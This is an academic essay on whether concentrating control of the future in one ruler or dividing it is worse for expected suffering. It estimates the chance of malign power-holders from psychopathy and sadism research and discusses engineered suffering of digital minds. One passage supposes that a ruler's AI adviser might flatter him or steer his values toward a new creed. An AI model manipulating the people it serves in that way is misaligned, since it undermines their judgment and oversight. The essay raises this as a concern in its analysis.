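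The reason people insure against ruin doesn't justify a more moderate aversion to risk, with *a* somewhat above 1, when suffering is spread across separate victims. People buy insurance because their last thousand pounds matter more to them than their first spare thousand, but the trillionth victim suffers no more than the first. Derek Parfit wrote that "the badness of extra suffering never declines", in a passage that the Center for Reducing Suffering quotes. His claim rules out an *a* below 1, but it gives no reason to think that each extra victim matters more than the last.

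A better argument is that total malign control would leave nobody to help the victims, whereas in a divided future somebody might eventually rescue them. The chance of rescue could be very important, but it should lower the estimate of how much harm a malign minority would do, and adding risk aversion for the same reason would count it twice. Adding risk aversion because rare catastrophes may account for most expected suffering would also be double counting, since *p* multiplied by all the resources already includes them.

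Suppose benign and malign actors create equal numbers of minds per unit of resources. A mind that will exist in one of these futures, without knowing where, then has a one in a hundred chance of ending up in a sadist's hands under either arrangement, so it has no reason of its own to prefer a single ruler who might be malign. The hope of a future with no hell at all still has a strong appeal, and guaranteeing a sadist a galaxy feels like complicity in what happens there in a way that running a small risk does not.

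There are also more theoretical objections. Moorhouse and MacAskill limit their analysis to moral views that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. One of these, continuity, requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. People who care only about the worst case violate this axiom, because they reject any gamble that includes the worst outcome, however unlikely.

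Suffering elsewhere in the universe causes another difficulty. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a sufficiently large universe very probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations. If some of those contain hells, no choice made on Earth can produce a universe without one, and no malign ruler from Earth could make more than a small difference to the total. People who care about the worst case or about a clean record could then keep their aims only by counting just the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that limiting the value of this difference violates stochastic dominance. Such a view can rank one option above another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall value, and a better chance of reaching some.

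Minimising expected suffering also has awkward consequences. It would mean accepting a certain hell covering a million star systems to avoid a one in 10¹⁵ chance of a hell covering all 10²² within reach, because the second hell would cover ten million systems in expectation. People who think it reasonable to ignore such tiny chances would disagree. However, a 1% or even 0.1% chance that a ruler is malign is far larger than that. For chances of that size, minimising expected suffering is the most defensible of the three aims, and a downside-focused person with this aim should favour whichever arrangement has less expected malign control. A person who remains moderately risk-averse should require *p* to be well below *s* before choosing a singleton.

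### When good and bad have limits

If value levels off as resources grow, the effect of a malign minority depends on whether good and bad each have their own limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish *joint* counting, which subtracts all the bad from all the good and then applies a limit to the result, from *separate* counting, which applies a limit to each before combining them.

Under separate counting, suppose the best possible amount of good is worth 1, the worst possible amount of bad is worth −*K*, and a 1% share of the universe is enough to reach either limit. The 1% assumption is plausible if the limits are low enough to match ordinary intuitions. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a pleasant society around a single star achieves at least half of all possible good, and one star system's worth of bad goes more than halfway to the lower limit.

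The divided future then reaches both limits and is worth 1 − *K*. A singleton is worth 1 if benign and −*K* if malign, so its expected value is (1 − *p*) − *pK*. Division is better only when *K* is below *p*/(1 − *p*). If the ruler has a 5% chance of being malign, this threshold is about 0.053, so the worst possible suffering would have to be at most about a twentieth as bad as the best possible happiness is good. If the two limits are equal, the divided future is worth 0 and the singleton 0.9, and division is better only if the ruler is more likely than not to be malign. Forethought similarly concludes that if executed threats use up even a small but meaningful fraction of resources, the future is worth zero at best on a view with limits of this kind.

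This is the strongest result in favour of concentration so far, but it depends on the lower limit. Once the malign 1% have reached that limit, nothing anyone does can make matters worse, so a 90% malign share would be no worse than a 1% share as long as the remaining 10% reached the upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill find any meaningful lower limit implausible for a similar reason. With such a limit, it could be right to add any amount of suffering for the sake of a little happiness in a world that was already close to the limit and had nothing good in it.

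They think the least implausible limited view may be one that counts good and bad separately and has no meaningful lower limit. On that view, *k* is enormous, and the comparison is again between *p* and *s*.

Joint counting gives yet another answer. Suppose value has both an upper and a lower limit, and the universe is large enough that almost any surplus of good or bad reaches one of them. If malign actors hold 1% and *k* is below 99, good outweighs bad and the divided future is worth almost the full 1, so it is better than any singleton with a meaningful chance of being malign, even one in a thousand. If *k* is above 99, bad outweighs good, the divided future falls to the lower limit, and almost any singleton is better. On this view, whether the divided future is good or bad overall also determines whether it is better than a singleton.

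That makes the ranking very fragile, since a *k* of 95 and a *k* of 105 lead to opposite choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar problem, which they call scale tipping. In their example, a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, so adding one pleasant society around a single star makes the whole a mostly great future. They find this strange, and it is a good reason not to base a decision about the whole future on joint counting.

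### The near-perfect paradise and the small hell

In a well-known thought experiment, one world contains a huge population of extremely happy people who each suffer once, and only slightly. Another contains a much smaller population living in unrelieved agony. If only suffering counts, and slight suffering adds up, then with enough happy people the first world contains more suffering than the second. A negative utilitarian would then have to prefer the world of agony. Almost everyone finds this absurd, and critics treat it as a reason to reject negative utilitarianism.

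Magnus Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* that the argument works only against views on which mild suffering can add up to something worse than extreme suffering. He rejects those views and gives severe suffering absolute priority over mild suffering. He also thinks it is misleading to call the slight bad a pinprick, as critics often do, because a blissful person might feel a pinprick and remain happy overall. To count as suffering in the relevant sense, the person's overall state has to be worse than neutral. On a scale where bliss is +100, that would be a sudden drop to −1, which may not seem so trivial.

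Vinding's main reply is a counterexample to the view that happiness can outweigh any suffering. In it, the members of a vast population are always at a wellbeing of +100, except for one brief moment each at +99. Creating a smaller population in constant agony would somehow raise all of those moments to +100. If there were enough blissful people, a classical utilitarian would have to approve. Vinding considers this worse than preferring the small hell to the paradise in the original case, because that paradise contained at least some suffering to prevent, while in his own case nobody was suffering until someone created the hell.

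Many readers will share that reaction, and it is some evidence for a high exchange rate or a threshold. It is less clear how strong this evidence is, because readers have to imagine an enormous number of tiny benefits and add them up. The survey participants who wanted 82% mild happiness to balance extreme suffering were very bad at sums of that kind.

The original objection compares two separate worlds, so it doesn't test what people think about a paradise that contains a hell. Vinding's counterexample is closer to a divided future because it has a happy majority and a guaranteed suffering minority. But in his example, the hell exists to give the majority slightly more pleasure, and the alternative is a world with no suffering. In a divided future, the majority gets no pleasure from the sadists' share, and the alternative is a ruler who might turn the whole universe into a hell.

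A fairer test would offer either a paradise in which one life in a hundred is certain to be agony, or a gamble with a 99% chance of a flawless paradise and a 1% chance of a universe containing nothing but agony. The view that no amount of bliss can outweigh a hell doesn't settle this choice, because the expected amount of agony is the same in both options.

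## How likely is a malign person to hold power?

Someone who wants to minimise expected suffering needs to know whether *p*, the chance that a sole ruler is malign, is larger than *s*, the malign share of a divided future. Nobody has measured either number, and *p* cannot be measured directly because no one has ever ruled the whole future. But psychologists have studied how common certain traits are and, less thoroughly, whether people with those traits gain power. Their work bears on both numbers because a sole ruler and the power-holders in a divided future would come from the same population.

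Let *b* be the fraction of adults who would deliberately cause large-scale suffering if they had the power. Two multipliers turn *b* into *s* and *p*. In a divided future, *w* is how many times as much the average malign person holds as the average other person. Under a singleton, *m* is how many times as likely a malign person is to become the ruler as anyone else. Then:

*s* = *wb* / (1 − *b* + *wb*)

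*p* = *mb* / (1 − *b* + *mb*)

Suppose one adult in a hundred is malign. If malign people in a divided future hold twice as much power as others on average, their share of power, *s*, is about 2%. If each malign person is five times as likely as anyone else to become sole ruler, the chance that the ruler is malign, *p*, is about 4.8%.

These formulas don't come from the literature and are only a way to keep track of the quantities. They imply that *p* is larger than *s* exactly when *m* is larger than *w*, whatever the value of *b*. So two people who agree about the multipliers should agree about which option has less expected malign control, even if one thinks a tenth of humanity is malign and the other thinks it is one in a million. The value of *b* still affects how bad both futures would be, and how much extra good would make up for extra malign control.

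### How common malign people are

Most of the research concerns psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation, a lack of guilt and, often, impulsive or antisocial behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, with an uncertainty range of 1.6% to 7.9%. Estimates from individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%.

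Some of this spread comes from where researchers set the cutoff for psychopathy. The usual standard is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which has 20 items that a clinician scores from an interview and case files. Most researchers count a score of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy. Studies that used the checklist or its short version give a combined rate of 1.2%. The remaining studies, most of which used self-report questionnaires, give 5.4%.

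The rate varied even more with the choice of participants. It was 8.1% among university students, who made up seven of the samples, and 1.9% among ordinary adults in the community. The lower figure is probably the better guide to people in general, although its margin of error runs from 0 to 5% and all the samples came from North America, Europe and Australia.

Few of these people would want to fill a galaxy with suffering. A psychopath cares little about other people's pain, which is different from wanting it. Sanz-García and colleagues describe an online survey by the psychologist Kevin Dutton in which the ten British professions with the most psychopathic traits included priests, chefs and civil servants as well as chief executives and lawyers. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, points out that even the link between psychopathy and ordinary violence is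 disputed.

The diagnosis also misses dangerous people. Only about 28% of homicide offenders reach the checklist's cut-off of 30. The checklist gives some of its points for juvenile delinquency and parole violations, so a cruel person with a clean record gets a lower score. Althaus and Baumann worry most about cold, manipulative people with enough self-control to stay out of prison and therapy, who therefore hardly appear in the data.

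Survey questions about cruelty are more relevant here. *What is malevolence?* reports answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a 16-item questionnaire on dark traits. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and 6.4% agreed strongly. About 21% agreed that they would take a punch if it meant that someone they disliked would get two. In a German household survey in 2021, around 12% said that they take revenge for a serious wrong.

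Such answers are hard to interpret. Some respondents were probably joking, and "some people" might mean an abusive former husband or a war criminal. But people tend to hide wishes of this kind, and a ruler with very advanced technology could fulfil them without having to go to hell or take the first punch.

Some fanatics would look normal on all of these tests. Someone who sincerely believes in retribution, and thinks wrongdoers should suffer even if it does no further good, may be affectionate at home and honest at work. Yet *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800.

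Famine and mismanagement may have killed more people under many of these regimes than deliberate cruelty did, but deaths that nobody wanted are weak evidence of what a ruler would do with unlimited means. Deliberate killings are better evidence of that, but they are still poor evidence about *b*, because a few fanatics can lead many followers and because fanaticism, presumably unlike sadism, can spread or fade within a generation.

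Any single value for *b* is therefore a judgement. One per cent seems a reasonable middle value. It is about half the rate of psychopathy among ordinary adults and less than a sixth of the proportion who strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer. The true figure could be 0.1% if hardly anyone would act on such a wish on a large scale, or 5% if fanaticism were widespread when people divided up the future.

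### Who reaches the top

Althaus and Baumann name about a dozen dictators who clearly had elevated dark traits, among them Saddam Hussein, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot. Such a list can't give a value for *m* without a count of all the autocrats who lacked those traits. Althaus and Baumann also concede that historians may look harder for dark traits in rulers who did great harm. They name five rulers who did comparatively well in rather autocratic systems: Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain.

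Their case rests more on motive and ability. Narcissists and Machiavellians want power and fame more than most people do, and someone who lies easily and feels little guilt has more ways to get them. *What is malevolence?* adds that narcissists often make a charming first impression, and that bold, grandiose people tend to be content with themselves, which may help them stay in office.

The same traits can also ruin careers. Impulsive psychopaths are more likely than other people to end up in prison, in psychiatric wards or homeless. Narcissists can lose support once others see through them. *What is malevolence?* cites a corporate study in which subordinates reviewed psychopathic managers badly, but some of those managers still got high marks from their superiors, who usually decide on promotions.

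On balance, the available measurements suggest that *m* is above 1, though they vary widely. A study that followed 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and having charge of other workers. Maier and colleagues found that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students, on a five-point scale, on six questions about dark traits. Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9% in samples from companies and other organisations. Compared with 1.9% in the community, that would be a multiplier of nearly 8. But the 12.9% figure comes from three studies with a total of 668 people, its margin of error runs from 3.2% to 24.7%, and the participants included advertising and procurement staff as well as bosses.

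A modest difference between two groups' averages can make a large difference in how many of their members are extreme. Suppose dark traits follow a bell curve and the highest-scoring 1% of people are malign. If the people who compete for supreme power score on average half a standard deviation above the general population, about 3.4% of them are malign, which makes *m* about 3.5. If they score on average one full standard deviation higher, about 9% are malign and *m* is about 10.

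Repeated selection also compounds any advantage. A malign person who is one and a half times as likely as others to win each of five promotions is about 7.6 times as likely to win all five. The advantage might not last for that many promotions, since a reputation for cruelty or dishonesty has more time to spread as a career goes on.

### Seizing power, inheriting it and being chosen

These averages hide big differences between routes to power. Violent seizure is the most worrying, because a contender who won't kill rivals is likely to lose to one who will. *What is malevolence?* cites research arguing that revolutionary politics selects for people who are ambitious, ruthless and tolerant of risk. It also suggests that some environments, such as the leadership of North Korea, may select so strongly for malevolence that its rate in the population barely matters.

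Still, violent competition probably raises the chance of a callous ruler more than the chance of a malign one, because a conqueror may kill anyone in the way but have no wish to hurt anybody once the war is over. Fanatics are a partial exception, because they have a cause that attracts followers and makes sacrifices worthwhile, which a lone sadist lacks. Stalin, for example, repeatedly risked prison for communism when its success looked very unlikely.

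Inheritance removes most of the competition for power, so an heir is a little like a ruler picked by lot. But dark traits are partly genetic, and a tyrant's child also grows up at the tyrant's court. Althaus and Baumann list both Kim Il-sung and his son Kim Jong-il as malevolent dictators.

The people who choose a leader can raise or lower *m*. Voters or colleagues may reject a cruel candidate, but in a crisis they may also want a strongman and mistake cruelty for strength. They may not know that they are choosing a future ruler. If control of advanced AI falls to whoever leads a government or an AI company at the time, voters, directors and investors will have chosen that person for other reasons.

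In that situation the candidates would be few and partly known. *What is malevolence?* describes estimating the risk either by assessing the powerful people themselves or by starting from the general population and adjusting. It takes the second approach, partly because discussing named individuals has obvious political and social downsides. But good information about the actual candidates should count for more than the multipliers.

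### Can screening keep malign people out?

Choosing a ruler very carefully might push *m* below 1. Suppose a test rejects 80% of malign candidates and 10% of the others. Malign candidates then pass 20% of the time and the others 90% of the time, so *m* is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

This assumes the candidates are ordinary people. If they have already come through a violent struggle with a multiplier of 10, the same test only brings *m* down to about 2.2. The winner is still more likely to be malign than someone picked at random, because the test is too weak to undo the earlier selection.

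No test this good exists. Althaus and Baumann point out that psychologists rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, in which an intelligent person can lie. Many dictators passed for selfless visionaries. Moral concern in one area also offers little reassurance. Hitler, for example, used to describe animal slaughter at dinner to discourage his colleagues from eating meat.

Asking people who know the candidate may help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *What is malevolence?* cites a study in which 91 leaders of organisations rated their own psychopathic traits and 264 subordinates rated them too. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In another study, women rated the manipulativeness of men they had been in a relationship with for about six years on average, and the correlation with the men's own answers was 0.32. These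 low figures make it hard to know whom to believe. They don't prove that the subordinates and partners were wrong, because the leaders and the men may have been dishonest or deceived themselves.

Screening would be much harder to apply to a divided future. A rejected candidate for ruler loses only a job, but if *b* is 1% and everyone had to pass the imaginary test to receive a share, more than a tenth of humanity would get nothing, and over nine in ten of those people would not be malign. Examining one person for years is also easier than examining billions. So good screening, if anyone develops it, would lower *p* more than *s*.

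### What power does to a ruler

The estimates so far treat character as fixed, but many people expect absolute power to turn even a decent person cruel. In 2026 one participant in the debate about obedient AI argued nearly the opposite. He pointed out that past rulers were never safe. A king who lost his throne might be tortured along with his family, his courtiers had reasons to lie to him, and his wealth came from his subjects' labour. A ruler with a loyal superintelligent AI would have no rivals to fear, honest advice whenever he wanted it and more wealth than he could use. He could be kind while giving up almost nothing. On this view, most people wish others more good than harm, and would become better still over decades or centuries of safety.

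He argues from history that much of the suffering under past rulers came from greed or incompetence. One of his examples is a regional party chief in Khrushchev's Soviet Union who promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Another of his examples is the Russian nobility, who he says exploited their serfs mainly for money and were seldom sadistic, though he admits that he learned about the period entirely from AI models. These cases support the claim that unlimited wealth and good advice would remove some common reasons for hurting people, but they offer little reason to think that malign people would improve.

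Critics of this view point to Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the people of the Congo horribly. Since he was the same man in both places, his character alone can't explain the difference, and the critics blame the lack of any check on his power in the Congo. Optimists reply that Leopold wanted rubber. If so, he acted out of greed, and neither side can learn much from the Congo about cruelty for its own sake.

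The argument for secure power makes an exception for truly cruel people. Long, safe reflection is supposed to make a person's values more consistent, which is good if they are mostly kind and terrible if they are mostly cruel. The argument's proponent estimates a 1–10% chance that a truly horrible person gains control, given the individuals most likely to control such an AI. He says that his uncertainty is large and his guesses are unreliable, because almost nobody has studied what people would do with unlimited power.

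Elsewhere in the debate he guesses that less than 1% of humanity is sadistic towards most others, perhaps much less. If both figures are right, a likely ruler is more dangerous than a person picked at random. Under equal shares, comparing *p* with *s* using his numbers supports dividing power. He still prefers concentrated power, mainly because he fears what would happen if many people had AI that could invent new weapons.

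Other participants doubt that safety would improve people even in the ordinary case, because comfort can make them complacent. People often rethink their values because something has gone wrong in their lives, and a ruler whose AI removes every frustration might never do so. One critic compares him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never has to grow up.

A ruler's AI adviser would also influence his beliefs. It might encourage him to notice contradictions in his values and think them through. It might just as easily tell him, perhaps correctly, that he would feel more fulfilled as a Confucian, a Scientologist or a follower of a new creed it had designed. Some rulers would ask their AI for flattery even if, as optimists expect, it flattered them only on request and they could hardly forget having asked.

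No amount of wealth can give everyone high status. Many rich people are already about as safe as anyone can be and still worry about what others think of them. Althaus agrees that zero-sum contests for status could become more common as scarcity declines. A ruler could win admiration most easily by making everybody's life wonderful. But some people enjoy high status mostly by humiliating others, and an insult could still hurt a ruler who was otherwise invulnerable.

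Complacency is more likely to lead to a dull or wasteful future than a cruel one, so it mainly affects *g_C*, the expected good under a singleton. A persuasive adviser and a wounded ego are more relevant to *p*, because they could turn a harmless ruler into a fanatic or an avenger. Even a small risk of this could outweigh a large improvement among malign rulers. Suppose 1% of new rulers are malign and secure power cures half of them, which lowers *p* to 0.5%. If it also turns 1% of the other rulers malign, *p* rises to about 1.5%. Making the remaining rulers kinder has little effect on *p*, because they already weren't malign.

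Experiments are unlikely to settle how large these effects are. A psychologist can put one volunteer in charge of another's pay for an afternoon, but that power is small and temporary, and the experimenter is watching. Such studies may help predict how a new manager will behave, though nobody can run one in which a person is safe from every threat for centuries. One of the open research questions listed in *What is malevolence?* is how far power increases malevolent behaviour.

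Secure power may affect people who each hold a secure galaxy in the same way it affects a sole ruler. If it corrupts or improves them at the same rate, *p* and *s* both change, but the comparison between them hardly changes. The relevant difference is that power-holders in a divided future have equals. Arguing with equals may improve their views, as Forethought suggested, but equals can also threaten them, and according to the argument for secure power, fear was one cause of past cruelty.

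### How the division of shares affects *s*

If everyone receives an equal share, *w* is 1 and *s* equals *b*. If shares follow existing wealth or power, the selection effects that make rulers dangerous return. Suppose 1% of all people are malign, but 5% of the richest tenth are, and that tenth owns 80% of all wealth. Malign people then own about 4.1% of the total, about four times their share of the population.

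That example is not an estimate. *What is malevolence?* cites research that links Machiavellianism to a desire for wealth and fame, and several dark traits to career success, but most people with successful careers don't make a fortune. Impulsive malign people who end up in prison or homeless also lower the average wealth of malign people. If power is divided by wealth, a multiplier of 2 seems reasonable, though the true value could be much higher or lower.

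Later trade could raise it, as in the auction of distant galaxies. A very unequal division would also bring *w* close to *m*. If five people who fought their way to the top hold almost everything, the expected malign share is roughly the chance that a given one of them is malign, so dividing power among them hardly lowers expected malign control.

### Rough ranges for *p* and *s*

The percentages in this table are judgements, calculated by applying the two formulas to low, middle and high guesses for *b*. The screened ruler is an ordinary person who has passed a test like the imaginary one above. The multipliers of 3 and 10 are close to what the bell curve gives for contenders who score half a standard deviation and one standard deviation above average, respectively.

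| Arrangement | Multiplier | Low (*b* = 0.1%) | Middle (*b* = 1%) | High (*b* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, equal shares per head | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| *s*, shares by wealth or power | 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| *p*, ordinary person with strong screening | 1/5 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| *p*, ruler picked by lot | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| *p*, winner of a peaceful contest | 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
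| *p*, winner of a violent contest | 10 | 1% | 9% | 34% |

Only numbers in the same column can be compared. Comparing a low *s* from one column with a high *p* from another would mean assuming that malign people are rare among shareholders but common in the population that produces rulers. In every column, *p* is several times as large as *s* if the contest for power is violent, even when shares follow wealth. If the contest is peaceful, *p* is still larger than *s*, but when shares follow wealth the gap is much smaller, and the uncertainty in both multipliers could easily reverse it.

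*p* falls clearly below *s* only with strong screening. Such screening requires a test far better than any now available, and candidates who have not already won a struggle for power. It also requires the people in charge to give up control to someone else, perhaps a stranger who never asked for it. Anyone ruthless enough to have won control would be among the least likely to give it up.

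## How much suffering would malign control cause?

Intensity, *e*, is meant to capture how much harm malign people would do with power, separately from the chance that they hold it. One malign person who controlled a galaxy might fill it with torture chambers, while another might torment a single old enemy and use the remaining resources to build palaces.

It helps to split *e* into two factors, although this split doesn't come from the literature. Let *f* be the fraction of their resources that malign actors spend on cruelty. Let *q* be the suffering each of those units produces, relative to the happiness benign actors get from an average unit. Then *e* = *fq*. If malign actors spend 1% of their resources on cruelty and *q* is 2, *e* is 0.02. With an exchange rate, *r*, of 10, the combined weight *k* is 0.2.

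The basic formula assumes that the other 99% of this person's resources produce nothing good. If he instead spends them as kindly as anyone else would, each unit he controls is worth 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79. By this arithmetic, the good in his share of the future far outweighs the harm to his victims.

### What different malign people want

Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering, at least in some contexts. "Intrinsic" excludes a general who bombs a city only to win a war, and a bullfighting fan who enjoys the spectacle but doesn't care about the bull. Sadism in this sense doesn't require enjoyment. Someone may want an enemy to suffer, and feel that justice has been done when he does, without taking pleasure in it. Statman, in *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for its Own Sake*, defines cruelty more narrowly,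 as a disposition to take delight in inflicting suffering.

Unconditional sadists want suffering whoever the victim is. Buhler mentions modern criminals who tortured strangers in ever more elaborate ways, sometimes knowing they would soon kill their victims. Other people want suffering only for those they think deserve it, such as a personal enemy, a criminal or a hated tribe.

Spite is directed at what people want, regardless of what they feel. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. A purely spiteful person might burn a dead author's last manuscript to thwart her wishes, even though she can no longer suffer from the loss. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, however, Buhler argues that people who thwart someone's wishes nearly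 always care about the reaction. He calls this spiteful sadism, and gives the example of a person who eats more meat to enjoy how much it upsets a vegetarian.

The table applies these motives to a future in which people can create digital minds. Its entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Motive | What limits the number of victims | Would newly created digital minds do? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting as much suffering as possible | Only resources | Yes, if the sadist thinks they can feel |
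| Wanting the experience of hurting someone | The sadist's time and attention | Yes, if they are convincing |
| Retribution | How many people seem guilty | Probably only copies of the guilty |
| Hatred of a group | The size of the group | Only if they count as members |
| Pure spite | How many beings have wishes to frustrate | Yes, even if they feel nothing |

A sadist who owned an empty galaxy could create trillions of digital minds to torment. If he had no spite, he would do so only if he believed they were conscious, because he would have no interest in tormenting something that had preferences but no feelings. But he wouldn't have to think they mattered morally. Statman argues that cruel people need no proper understanding of their victims' moral standing. If the minds turned out not to be conscious, nobody would have suffered.

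A ruler can cause an enormous amount of suffering even with relatively few victims. A vengeful ruler who kept a million enemies in agony for a billion years would cause 10¹⁵ person-years of suffering, probably hundreds of times the combined length of all human lives so far. He would need only a tiny part of a galaxy to do this. Some doctrines put hardly any limit on retribution, because they condemn sinners to eternal torment and every generation produces more sinners. Macé and colleagues note that various belief systems have included such punishments.

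They also think that an unconditional wish to do great harm to others is rare in humans, while a wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is ubiquitous. If very powerful people are like people in general in this respect, most malign actors would eventually run out of people they wanted to harm.

### Is suffering cheaper to produce than happiness?

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computers designed only to feel. He calls hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy *hedonium*, and hardware that produces the most pain *dolorium*. By default, he expects the two to be equally efficient.

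Animals seem to be a counterexample, since their worst pains are often stronger than their best pleasures. Shulman attributes this to evolution, because a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than one act of sex can increase it. The animal therefore needs a stronger motive to avoid the injury than to seek sex. An engineer who sets pain or pleasure to the maximum isn't bound by this difference. If an experience matters because of its links to memory, decisions and conscious reflection, creating those links would presumably take about the same resources for pleasure as for pain.

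In the essay's comments, Gwern objects that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states of mind may be easier to reach than pleasant ones. Anyone can cause horrific pain by stimulating the right nerves, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replies that evolution wired animals this way because damage is easy to detect in one spot, and that artificial minds needn't copy the wiring. Gwern then asks whether these minds would know the truth about the world around them. If a mind is happy only when the world is good, somebody has to make it good, which takes more work than ruining it. Symmetry between pain and pleasure is therefore more plausible for minds sealed off from the world than for minds that live in it.

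Knutsson doubts that the comparison has a clear meaning. Nobody could say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without a unit for measuring each, and he thinks pleasure and pain have the same problem. Some philosophers propose the just noticeable difference as a unit, meaning the smallest change in a feeling that someone can detect. But hardware designed to produce as many of these differences as possible might not seem to suffer very badly. Knutsson also points out that efficient pleasure needn't be intense, since the most efficient way to produce a large total might be a huge number of mild pleasures. Shulman's comparison excludes the resources needed to build the hardware, and dolorium could be easier to build even if it ran no more efficiently.

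The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* raises a more basic objection by questioning why anyone should start from symmetry. On some Epicurean views, pleasure reaches its limit when nothing disturbs a person, so no bliss can match the worst agony. If so, *e* has no meaningful value, because its denominator is an amount of happiness that nobody can produce. The choice between a singleton and a divided future then depends only on expected suffering. The Center also expects very intense suffering to remain useful for motivating minds in competitive futures. That would make suffering more common, but it would not reduce the resources a sadist needs to produce it.

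If pain and pleasure can be measured on a common scale at all, it is reasonable to start by assuming that engineered minds could experience roughly as much of one as the other, with some allowance for the possibility that pain is easier to produce. But even a tenfold difference between hedonium and dolorium (matter optimized for pleasure and for pain) would matter less than whether anyone builds either. Shulman notes that life as we know it produces pain and pleasure at a very low density compared with what technology could achieve. Kind people may not want hedonium, and many would rather create free and varied lives.

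Someone who wanted as much suffering as possible would have no such scruples. If kind people filled their galaxies with ordinary happy lives and a sadist filled his with dolorium, *q* could be in the thousands or far higher. But if the sadist insisted on human victims in a real dungeon while his neighbours ran hedonium, *q* would be far below 1.

Because *e* multiplies *r*, a classical utilitarian, whose *r* is 1, has the same *k* if they think *e* is 1,000 as someone with an *r* of 1,000 who thinks *e* is 1. Knutsson warns that when two people disagree about how much hedonium would make up for some dolorium, they may be disagreeing about ethics or about engineering. It is also easy to count intensity twice, by including it in *e* and then choosing a high *r* because torture is so intense.

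### Would malign people spend everything on cruelty?

The formulas so far have used the same *e* for every malign actor, however much he controls, which is probably their least realistic assumption. The fraction of their resources that malign people spend on cruelty may depend on how much they have. If it didn't, a low fraction would reduce the harm under both arrangements equally.

Sadists will go to some trouble to hurt people. Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* describes an experiment in which participants could blast an innocent opponent with white noise. Among people who scored high on one of the dark traits, only sadists made the noise worse once they realised the opponent wouldn't fight back. They were also the only ones willing to spend extra time and energy for the chance to blast the opponent. However, a little effort in a laboratory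 is poor evidence of what sadists would do if they controlled a galaxy.

Malign people also want comfort, company and admiration, and their revenge may end. Buhler quotes a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues reporting that people deciding how severely to punish someone care more about matching the offence than about preventing future harm. A person who thinks this way could eventually feel that the offender had been punished enough. But Macé and colleagues note that human vengeance is sometimes disproportionate.

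Abundance could make a weak malign wish much more important. One hopeful argument is that selfish wants are limited, so a rich ruler would have plenty left to spend on kindness. But he could also spend it on cruelty. If his only wish that keeps growing with his resources is a mild wish for more sinners to suffer, he might spend almost everything on it once he had all the palaces he wanted.

### When a limited amount of cruelty is enough

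Suppose a thousand people hold equal shares of the future and 1% of them are malign. Each malign person wants to devote 0.01% of all resources to cruelty, and no more. That is a tenth of one share, so all ten can do it, and together they use 0.1% of all resources. A ruler picked at random from the same people has a 1% chance of being malign and, if malign, would also use only 0.01%, so the expected amount is 0.0001%. The divided future therefore has a thousand times as much expected deliberate cruelty, even though *p* and *s* are both 1%.

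This holds even if the ruler is certain to be malign. He would use only 0.01%, a tenth of what the ten malign shareholders use, because there would be one appetite to satisfy instead of ten.

The gap is smaller if malign people want the same thing and don't mind who does it. Suppose all ten hate the same group, and punishing it takes 0.01% of all resources. Once one of them has punished the group, the others are satisfied. In the divided future, 0.01% of all resources then goes to punishment, which is still a hundred times the expected amount under a random ruler.

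Satiable malice therefore favours concentration, but it also lowers the stakes. Suppose each unit that malign people spend on cruelty does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent benignly does good, and they spend the rest as benign people would. The divided future is then worth about 0.90 and the random ruler's future about 0.9999. If dividing power added 0.4 to expected good through trade and cooperation, as in an earlier example, concentration would be better only if each unit spent on cruelty did more than about 400 times as much harm as a unit spent benignly does good.

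### When only great power brings cruelty out

Some people might instead become cruel only after they had satisfied all their other wants, or only when nobody could punish them. The table covers the same thousand people but varies how the malign ones spend.

| What each malign person spends on cruelty | Total in a divided future | Expected total under a random ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01% of all resources | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
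| A tenth of whatever he holds | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Everything he holds beyond the first 1% of all resources | 0 | 0.99% |

In the last row, no shareholder is rich enough to start, while a malign ruler would spend 99% of the universe on cruelty.

A threshold that high is hard to believe if wealth is the only reason for it. With about 10²² star systems within reach, each of a thousand shareholders would own 10¹⁹. Even if ten billion people shared them equally, each would have a trillion. It would be very strange for someone to stay harmless with a trillion star systems and become cruel only with more.

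The cap of 0.01% is just as strange, since it allows each malign person 10¹⁸ star systems. Someone who only wanted to hurt a list of enemies would hardly need one. Ten such people would use ten star systems in a divided future, compared with an expected hundredth of one under a random ruler. The ratio is still a thousand to one, but the amounts are so small that only someone who has an enormous exchange rate or gives suffering absolute priority would base the choice on them.

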